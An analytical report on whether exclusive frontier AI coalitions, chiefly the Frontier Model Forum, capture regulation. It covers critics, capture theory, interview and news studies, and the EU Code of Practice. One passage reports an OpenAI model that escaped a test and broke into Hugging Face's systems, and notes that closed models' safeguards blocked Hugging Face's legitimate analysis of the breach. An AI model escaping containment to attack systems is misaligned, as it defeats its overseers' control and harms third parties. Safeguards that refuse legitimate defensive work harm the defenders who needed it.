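# Do exclusive frontier AI coalitions capture regulation and shut out competitors?

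## The coalitions and their critics

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organization in which six of the largest American AI developers work together on the safety of their most powerful models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing these models, funds research, and runs a private channel where members warn one another of threats. Several of these companies have since entered further agreements, and in September 2026 three of them were planning an authority to set standards for the industry.

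The Forum has had critics since its first weeks. They argue, roughly, that companies which agree among themselves on what counts as safe AI will end up shaping the law in their own favour and keeping smaller rivals out. This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. But the critics mean quite different things by it, and some would be dismayed by the remedies that others propose.

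A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. Legislators need a more fixed definition, and they have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model* that European Union law flags models at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model can therefore exceed the EU threshold without reaching the one in either state.

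An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models over the internet. A frontier coalition is a group of leading AI developers that chooses its own members and works on safety practice or standards.

### The Frontier Model Forum

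The Frontier Model Forum's requirements for membership have changed since its launch. The joint announcement of July 2023, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that definition excludes every existing model. The current definition, in the Forum's *Our mission*, is easier to apply. It covers general-purpose models that outperform, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum describes this definition as deliberately broader than the state of the art, and a developer some months behind the leaders could meet it.

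Capability is only part of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must also

- acknowledge in public that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, in a process that can delay or suspend a release;
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society;
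- take part in the Forum's activities and help to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

When Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, it required them to show that they were building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards. The Forum has had six members since then. Its criteria do not specify a sum of money, a procedure for deciding on applications or a way to appeal.

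The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category in American tax law for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, repeated that policy in his June 2026 testimony to a US House committee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), and said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. But he also urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, and to clarify what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law.

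Whether that counts as lobbying depends on the definition. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, applies the word to any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), published on the day of the launch, reports his view and describes the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. The five written comments that the Forum has sent to US government bodies would also qualify under Fagan's definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists them openly, with dates.

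An operating board made up entirely of representatives of the member companies oversees the director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six, one for each company. Four have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles, which is a little surprising for a body whose stated strength is technical expertise. The founders had promised an advisory board "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months of the launch, and an earlier version of the Forum's *Our mission* still announced one, with members from universities and civil society. The present version mentions only the operating board.

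Members' fees fund the Forum's small budget. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and somewhat more than half of its spending goes to programmes. A separate $12 million AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. Its money came from the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, managed the fund until announcing its own closure in June 2025, after which the Forum took over. One product of the grants is the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure how well an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory.

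That test is typical of the Frontier Model Forum's interests. The Forum concentrates on what this report calls catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm, and what the Forum calls "significant risks to public safety and security". Its website lists five workstreams: biology, cyber attack and defence, nuclear matters, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks in which companies set out how they will manage such risks. None is dedicated to discrimination, surveillance, copyright or working conditions. In 2023 the founders also wanted to support uses of AI against climate change and cancer, but the three mandates the Forum gives today (best practice, science, and information sharing) do not include that aim.

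By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Some explain basics, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points). Others come closer to setting norms. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Also in March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information on three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as flaws in models, threats of theft or tampering, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

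All of this is voluntary guidance and exchange. The Forum cannot fine anyone or keep a rival's product off the market. If it influences regulation, it does so indirectly, when officials model requirements for everyone on the practices of six companies.

### Bodies with wider membership

Other AI industry bodies are larger than the Forum. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016, includes companies, universities, charities and media organisations. In 2023 the Forum's founders cited it as a valuable effort they hoped to work with. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with more than fifty companies and research institutions, promotes open development of AI. Many people regard it as a counterweight to the Forum, though Meta belongs to both.

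The difference in scale can be very large. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) develops common technical standards for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). It counted 305 member organisations in October 2026, less than a year after its launch. The Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada were among the newest.

Three hundred organisations can reasonably agree on how software agents should connect to one another, but sharing the details of an unrepaired flaw in a leading model with that many would be risky, since each extra recipient could leak them. Security is therefore a reason to keep membership of the information-sharing channel small, independent of any wish to exclude competitors. It is less clear why that reason would apply to writing best practice, which the Forum publishes anyway.

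### Who objects, and to what

Smaller developers complained early. Soon after the launch, Jaeger Glucina, managing director of the legal AI company Luminance, wrote in *Why big tech shouldn't dictate AI regulation* that regulation which follows only big tech's lead will have an anti-competitive effect, and that people shouldn't be shy of suggesting that this is the aim. She offers no evidence about the founders' intentions. Her concern is that lawmakers could design rules around general-purpose models, which need huge amounts of capital, and forget about specialised models like the ones Luminance sells.

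The Canadian developer Cohere, which is not a member of the Forum, is a more awkward critic because it does build general-purpose models. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a submission to the US Senate, describes the company as a frontier developer that competes with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic and has not taken billions from a technology giant. In September 2026, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to leaving a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

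Open-source advocates worry more about losing the right to publish models than about the cost of rules. In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories acknowledged that open models carry risks, but argued that proprietary models do too, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which joined the Forum seven months later.

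This camp gained its own coalition in July 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and some thirty other partners, complaining that too much of the infrastructure for AI security is closed. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes a case that supports the complaint. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had tried to use closed frontier models to analyse a break-in on its systems, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. It turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead. A week later OpenAI revealed that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test. The episode shows that restrictions on closed models can hamper defenders, but not how much the free release of weights helps attackers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in wide distribution, because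 it sells chips for running models.

Researchers who study AI ethics and AI's effects on society raise concerns other than competition. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*, Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum "in principle" but thought its plans too technical, since responsible development also involves wider social questions. She also warned against conflicts of interest in judging the technology's effects on the world. Admitting more members without changing the Forum's five workstreams would not address her first objection.

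Writers on markets had addressed the subject before the Forum existed, and they disagree about the remedy. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in the *New York Times* in May 2023 that AI could entrench the dominance of large technology firms, because a few of them control the raw materials that newcomers need. She wanted regulators to enforce the law vigorously. A month later the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that large AI companies should be allowed to build as fast as they like, but that governments should not protect them as a cartel on the basis of mistaken claims about risk.

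These complaints conflict. Andreessen and Glucina fear rules so demanding that only giants can meet them. Fagan, in his interview with Confino, worried about lax policies that the industry has virtually co-written, and he put the burden of preventing them on policymakers. In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, calls on democracies to build public institutions that oversee the technology. Andreessen could see a strong regulator of that kind as exactly what he warned about.

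Critics with different interests also agree on some points. In Fortune's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction* (2023), Gomez dismissed fears of human extinction as a distraction in June 2023, and many ethics researchers share that view. But a company selling language models may not want the rules on discrimination or copyright that those researchers would write.

The coalition may also be too divided to do what its critics fear. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told ITPro in 2023 that the chance of "diehard competitors" reaching a common solution and getting it adopted everywhere was practically zero. The information-sharing agreement shows that they can agree on some things, but her prediction has held up better on public policy. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five Forum members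 and found that Anthropic wants a government agency able to block dangerous releases, Google prefers that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejects any review before release. The members also disagree about open weights. When Nvidia's chief executive circulated a letter supporting them in July 2026, the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it, as did Cohere, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026).

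### Coalitions and agreements, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: the four companies about to found the Forum, together with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, agree to voluntary safeguards at the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish frameworks for managing risk. Benjamin, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*, names all six of the Forum's present members among them.
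- March 2025: the Forum's members sign their information-sharing agreement.
- First half of 2026: Anthropic begins Project Glasswing, which helps trusted security specialists use advanced AI to find and repair software flaws.
- July 2026: Nvidia and its partners launch the Open Secure AI Alliance.
- September 2026: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to open by early 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
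- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of AI companies. It has no penalties and no timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported.

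## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

People who allege regulatory capture may be complaining about too much regulation, as Andreessen does, or too little, as Fagan does. The term covers both complaints because economists and political scientists have broadened its meaning over the past fifty years.

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes him and explains the reasoning. A few companies stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, while its cost is spread over so many people that hardly anyone finds it worth fighting. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers one dollar a year and brings five companies 20 million dollars each. The companies will hire lawyers to defend the rule,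 but no consumer will spend an afternoon fighting it to save a dollar.

In Stigler's model of regulatory capture, companies want strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because they keep out newcomers. Most people who discuss regulatory capture in AI still have this model in mind, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024).

Later writers broadened the definition. In a 2006 literature review, Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture broadly as any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and narrowly as the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should be controlling them. The broad sense is too broad to support an accusation, since it includes a disability charity persuading a ministry to require wheelchair ramps. The narrow sense doesn't fit AI very well, because the leading developers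 compete with one another.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as the repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interest, through the industry's intent and action. Carpenter's chapter on American drug regulation also discusses a form that Stigler's model leaves out, which he calls corrosive capture, in which the industry weakens regulation instead of using it against rivals.

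Wei and colleagues, at Harvard and the research organisation RAND, drew on this work for a two-part test of regulatory capture. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. If legislators write a useless AI law out of ignorance, with no company involved, that is not capture. Nor is it capture if a company persuades them to pass a law that benefits the public. Wei and colleagues regard some influence of this kind as inevitable and even desirable, because companies know things about their systems that regulators need to know. A company that lobbies hard for a bad law and loses has not captured regulation either, because its lobbying did not change the policy outcome.

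### Strict rules and weak rules

Stigler described capture by strict rules, in which incumbents, the companies already in the market, gain by demanding rules that keep competitors out. In capture by weak rules, industry gains because the rules are lax, voluntary or absent.

Each kind of capture calls for different evidence. If incumbents have used strict rules to protect themselves, there should be competitors who gave up, or never started, because of a requirement that does little for the public. If industry has won weak rules, there should be harm, or at least serious danger, that a reasonable rule would have prevented. Without such evidence, a critic could call every strict rule the first kind of capture and every lenient rule the second, and nothing could prove the critic wrong.

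Dickinson describes how strict AI rules might come about. Regulators struggle to recruit specialists, and even a good specialist in a government office cannot see how a company adjusts its systems in use or weighs one risk against another. Officials therefore ask the companies, which present their own internal habits as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different designs or less money will find them hard to copy.

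This could easily describe the Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly to publish best practice. But Dickinson wants legislatures to leave new technology largely to the courts and to long-established general law, and his example is ambiguous. In 2018 California rushed through a consumer privacy act to head off a ballot initiative that promised robust protections, and lawmakers relied in part on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. The lobbyists clearly had influence, but if they helped to soften what voters would otherwise have approved, the act is at least as good an example of weak rules as of strict ones.

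Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and says AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. Dickinson cites the article for three features that make AI vulnerable: rapid innovation, regulators who know much less than companies do, and the concentration of resources in a few hands. These are good reasons to expect capture, but an industry could have all three without having been captured. Metcalf concludes by calling for caution.

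A rule can also be strict and weak at once. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid spending more on compliance while competitors have to come up to their level. The rule would cost competitors a good deal, but the public might get little extra safety from it. A coalition that writes down its members' existing practices is well placed to supply the text for such a rule.

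Some complaints about AI policy concern neither strictness nor laxity. Among the captured outcomes that Wei and colleagues list are

- product standards that favour particular companies;
- rules that strike a poor balance between values, for instance between safety and justice;
- enforcement that spares some companies;
- agencies without the money to do their work;
- poor federal policies that override those of the states.

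Ethics researchers such as Kate Devlin object to the Forum's choice of subjects because of how it balances values. They could be right even if every resulting rule were affordable for small developers and effective against the danger it addressed.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies seldom ask openly for protection from competition, and often they don't need to. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described alliances between people who want the same rule for different reasons. His example was the ban on Sunday sales of alcohol in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because it removed their legal competition one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law without mentioning the bootleggers.

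The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It says many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere. In its account, they keep lawmakers focused on certain dangers, which narrows the range of policies lawmakers consider. Companies with the technical knowledge then shape the details in their own favour and raise their rivals' costs, and the law's moral purpose makes it politically easy to go along with them.

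The Institute points to fierce competition as a motive for capture. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and reports that the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Companies under that much pressure might well want protection from competitors, but judging by these figures, they don't seem to have it yet.

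A bigger problem is the Institute's claim that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for the law directly, and that it harms consumers and innovation just as much. That follows only if the rule is a bad one. If Sunday drinking did serious harm, the ban may have been good policy however much the bootleggers earned. If some AI models can help people make biological weapons, requiring companies to test for this may be worthwhile even though it suits those that already do. Yandle's story explains who supports a rule, but judging whether the rule is worth having requires looking at the danger and at the rule itself.

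The "bootleggers and Baptists" story can also apply to deregulation. Sincere advocates of open models want much the same light regulation as a chip maker such as Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in those models.

Critics of the Forum who use this theory should also note that the R Street Institute recommends private governance in place of public regulation. Its examples of promising voluntary bodies include the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. The Institute argues that several private schemes competing for users' trust are harder to capture than one regulator. The Forum, a single body run by six of the largest developers, doesn't fit that model well, but the Institute would presumably still prefer it to a federal licensing agency.

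### The critics' argument in steps

The case against frontier coalitions is easier to examine as a series of claims:

1. The coalition is closed, because its members decide who joins.
2. The coalition shapes the rules that governments adopt.
3. Those rules favour its members over other developers.
4. The public loses as a result.

Critics rarely distinguish between these claims and often use evidence for one to support another. For example, the Forum's membership criteria are good evidence that it is closed, but no evidence that the public has lost anything.

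A rule that favours members does not necessarily harm the public. The members may have adopted a useful precaution early, and a law that extends it to everyone would then suit them and protect the public too. Capture also does not require a closed coalition. A trade association open to every AI company could win weak rules that benefit all its members, large and small, at the public's expense. People who fear lax regulation therefore need to show only that the coalition shaped the rules and that the public lost. Small developers such as Luminance must also show that the rules favour members. Closed membership is a reason for suspicion, because outsiders who might have objected to a practice were not there when the members agreed on it.

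The hardest words in the list to prove are "as a result". If a legislature passes a law that closely resembles a coalition's guidance, officials may have copied the guidance, both texts may have drawn on the same research, or the companies may have adopted the practice because they expected the law. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

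Tran and colleagues examined the written comments that American agencies usually have to invite from the public when they plan a rule. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources that each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses did. We would expect the opposite if this were a case of information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain control by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can.

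Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies make informal arguments in their own names and leave the formal evidence to their trade associations. The Forum, a trade association that submits its own comments, may provide such evidence for its members.

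This evidence covers only public comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture, but they add that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Comments may also have little effect on the rules. One study they review, of 854 federal rules, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

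### What policy experts feared in 2024

Because so much influence takes place in private, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who observe it. One of the researchers conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, staff of American think tanks and advocacy groups, and four experts from think tanks in the EU and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

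Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions they take seriously, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers through meetings, hearings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews raised industry's influence on academic research, and nine raised information management, where companies withhold some facts about their systems and publicise others. Influence through the media and the prestige of technical experts and chief executives came up in seven interviews each. One interviewee said elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

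Some of what the interviewees said about agenda-setting applies directly to coalitions. Their examples included Anthropic's 2023 safety policy for itself and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House that year. One think-tank executive thought that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this need not be harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. An expert at a technical research organisation said that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. The Forum works to produce industry consensus, and its May 2025 brief on biological risk describes one. The interviews therefore give some support to the claim that coalitions can shape rules, though the remark about consensus came from one person, who was speaking about industry in general.

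Wei and colleagues also describe private regulator capture, a category that seems to fit bodies like the Forum well. It occurs when industry influences a private organisation that does a regulator's work, such as an auditor or a standards body. For example, a company might help to write a standard that regulators then adopt. This was not among the six mechanisms that interviewees raised most often, but academic writers appear more worried about it. In a separate review of 120 articles on AI policy, Wei and colleagues found that 29 discussed it, as many as discussed information management and slightly more than discussed agenda-setting. But most of the articles gave the whole subject of capture a paragraph at most.

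The category doesn't fit a frontier coalition perfectly, either, because industry already runs the coalition and has no need to capture it. The important question is then how far governments come to rely on the coalition's work.

When discussing outcomes, most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on businesses that use AI models instead of those that build them, and governments that rely on self-regulation. One European expert counted a generous exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act among industry's attempts to weaken the law, though open-source advocates would call it a protection against capture.

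Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those played it down. A think-tank executive said that developers were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That may have been fair in early 2024, but it was bound to change soon. An economist said that regulatory barriers don't matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, presumably because the expense keeps newcomers out anyway. This is a good point about rivals at the frontier, but it doesn't apply to a company that builds smaller or more specialised models and is caught by rules meant for the largest developers.

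Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. Their view is not a reliable guide today. In early 2024 no law on general-purpose AI was in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so there was very little to capture. The sample was also small and not random, and interviews are better at showing which channels of influence are heavily used than whether that influence changed policy.

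When asked what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest, the interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but beyond that they were divided among fairness, innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and several others. This is a problem for the test itself, because people who disagree about what the public interest is will also disagree about which policies go against it.

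Wei and colleagues advise against declaring AI policy captured while the debate continues. They warn that such accusations can themselves do damage, citing a study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of the taxi and ride-hailing trade. They also question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations serve their own interests, giving Andreessen and Yann LeCun as examples.

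### Counting capture in the news

Two years later another group of researchers was much less hesitant. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a paper of May 2026, set out to map the whole range of methods that AI companies use. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and they read up on the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries. The result was a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

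- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own a stake in a company they oversee;
- market influence, such as setting standards through a dominant position;
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring or misreading existing laws;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

Birhane and colleagues list "standard setting in consortia" under market influence, and define it as the use of favourable consortia to develop, set and dictate standards or practices without other relevant stakeholders. This is very nearly the charge against the Forum, though "dictate" is too strong for voluntary guidance.

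They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that the experts had built up. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods: October 2023 to February 2024, around the AI summit in Britain and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act; April to June 2024, around the summit in South Korea; and January to March 2025, around the summit in France. Two researchers independently read each article and noted every mechanism they saw.

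In their first readings, the pairs agreed exactly on 21 articles, shared at least one mechanism on another 44, and shared none on 35. Each pair then discussed its disagreements, settled on a joint answer, and dropped any mechanism that either reader thought had too little evidence. The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the experts' own articles and 170 in those from Reuters. They found no capture in 11 of the Reuters reports.

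Some disagreement is expected with 27 labels, and discussion can catch evidence that one reader missed, but a different pair of readers might well have reached a different total. The choice of articles also mattered a great deal. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

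Many of the 249 instances might also fail the test that Wei and colleagues proposed. The instances often involved violations or contentious readings of copyright, privacy, labour and antitrust law. A company that breaks copyright law may do damage without influencing a policymaker or changing a policy. An "instance" in this study is a report of conduct that could contribute to capture, or that shows contempt for regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study is descriptive and interpretive. They do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and they make no claim about what effect the mechanisms had on regulation.

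Birhane and colleagues make bolder claims elsewhere. In the paper, they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and in a summary for the public, they present their work as pinpointing a growing threat to the rule of law. Such a threat may exist, but a count of mechanisms in 100 news articles can't establish it.

The study offers little evidence about closed coalitions. The ten most frequent mechanisms accounted for half of all instances, and none belonged to the market influence category, which includes standard setting in consortia. This is more likely because the work of standards committees seldom makes the news, but it could also be mild evidence that coalitions matter less than lobbying or public relations. The Forum also launched before the first of the three periods, although its expansion and information-sharing agreement fell within the other two.

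In 49 of the 100 articles, the researchers also found arguments that served to justify the conduct they had identified, and they sorted these into 11 groups. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. It was followed by complaints about red tape (15 articles), appeals to the national interest (often in the form of a race with other countries), and appeals to competitiveness (12 articles). Less common arguments included that rules are inconsistent between countries, that lawmakers are ignorant, and that innovation should come first and regulation later.

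Nearly all of these are arguments for less regulation, and catastrophic risk is not among the 11. This fits poorly with the view that AI companies emphasise disaster to obtain strict rules that only they can meet. In these articles the companies and their allies mostly argued against regulation, as the experts of 2024 would have predicted. There was also an opportunity to record talk of catastrophe, because the British summit was largely about the dangers of frontier AI.

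The absence is not conclusive, because the researchers collected arguments that accompanied conduct they had already labelled as capture, and their labels lean toward capture that produces weak rules. Their list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, unless one stretches the entry for hyping a technology's capabilities. If a chief executive called for licences because AI might kill everyone, the researchers might not have labelled it as capture.

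Self-regulation, one of the rarer arguments, is the closest to what a frontier coalition might put forward. Companies that use it accept that AI needs rules but prefer industry-led pledges and codes of conduct that nobody enforces. Tran and colleagues mention work by Yew and Judge, which found that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. If so, concern about catastrophe need not lead to strict rules. A coalition that competently studies the worst dangers could reassure legislators enough that they leave oversight to its members.

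## Closed membership and influence on the rules

The Frontier Model Forum is closed, but it is harder to tell from its member list whether it has shut anyone out. A developer may be missing because the Forum refused it, because it never applied, or because it didn't want to pay the fees or publicly declare that frontier models are risky.

Apart from the private warnings, non-members mainly miss the discussions behind the Forum's briefs. Reading a brief a few months late hardly matters unless a government turns it into a rule. By then, members may have been following the practice it describes for years.

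### How a private practice can become law

A company's working habit can become a legal duty in four steps:

1. A coalition describes the practice in an issue brief or technical report.
2. It recommends the practice to a government body, usually in a public comment.
3. Officials, or the experts who draft for them, put the practice into guidance, a code or a statute.
4. A law or contract makes following that text an accepted way to comply.

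The Forum's own comments document the first two steps. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) cited its own issue brief on basic security practices in its reply and asked NIST to clarify marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools.

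How risky a new model appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. If developers may compare it with everything already on the market, one reckless release lowers the standard for every developer. If they may compare it only with search engines and textbooks, many more models will look dangerous, including open-weight ones. Companies that help define the comparison can therefore influence which developers face which obligations, without asking for a new law.

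The other four comments are also technical. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) covers AI models for chemistry and biology, which include protein-design tools that university laboratories also build. In its response to the White House's request for ideas on an AI Action Plan, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) called it essential to measure advanced AI better and manage its risks better. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also commented on the outline of a NIST standard for testing AI, drawing on its members' expertise and "the consensus we have developed". The Frontier Model Forum (2026) responded to a consultation on the security of AI agents and thanked the government for developing voluntary guidelines.

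The Forum's lobbying record is thin. It submitted all five comments at an agency's invitation, and none concerns a bill before Congress. Four went to NIST or a centre within it, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The members also lobby separately in their own names. Still, the Forum offers agencies a ready-made industry consensus, which one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees considered the biggest channel of influence.

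Other organisations can use the same channel. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments in the consultation on AI agents, so the Forum was one participant among many. But an official with 80 comments to read may pay more attention to the one that represents six of the companies whose products the guidance covers. Testing this would require comparing the drafts from before and after the consultation to see whose suggestions were adopted.

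Voluntary guidance can also become a requirement later, and critics of industry influence sometimes propose this themselves. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the administration to have NIST develop methods for evaluating models. Companies would have to complete an evaluation based on NIST's best practices and be cleared for release before they could win federal contracts. Under that plan, wording from a Forum brief could become part of the requirements for selling to the government. The plan might still be good, but it would make the consultations at NIST much more important than they look.

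### The EU Code of Practice

Europe has already taken the last step. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, spells out how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, according to the law firm Sidley (2025). This first required the EU's member states and the European Commission to endorse the Code, which they did within weeks. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that the Code has baseline requirements for all providers and a second tier, on safety and security, for models that pose "systemic risk". The second tier covers largely the same topics as the Forum's work.

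Many groups helped draft the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, but they did not all have the same access. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* says nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including academics, civil society organisations and the Partnership itself. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes gathering feedback through a survey, working group meetings and workshops for providers, which gave companies that build models a channel of their own.

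Providers seem to have benefited from it. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in a statement that providers had "obtained important concessions". He and four colleagues also alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risk. If the deleted parts served the public, this would be consistent with capture by weak rules. But Benifei also thought the final text contained important protections for fundamental rights and copyright.

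But his complaint is about model providers in general, including European companies outside the Forum, such as Mistral. To show that the Forum in particular shaped the Code, a critic would have to find a measure in it that first appeared in a Forum document rather than in the safety frameworks that members publish individually.

The Code shows that openness makes changes easier to trace, even though it did not stop providers from winning concessions. Because the drafters had published earlier versions, the five politicians could say which parts had been removed and when, and anyone can check whether they are right.

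### The unpublished White House framework

In the United States, a few companies recently saw and edited a rule that is still not public. The government chose those companies, and the published accounts describe them as acting for themselves rather than through the Forum.

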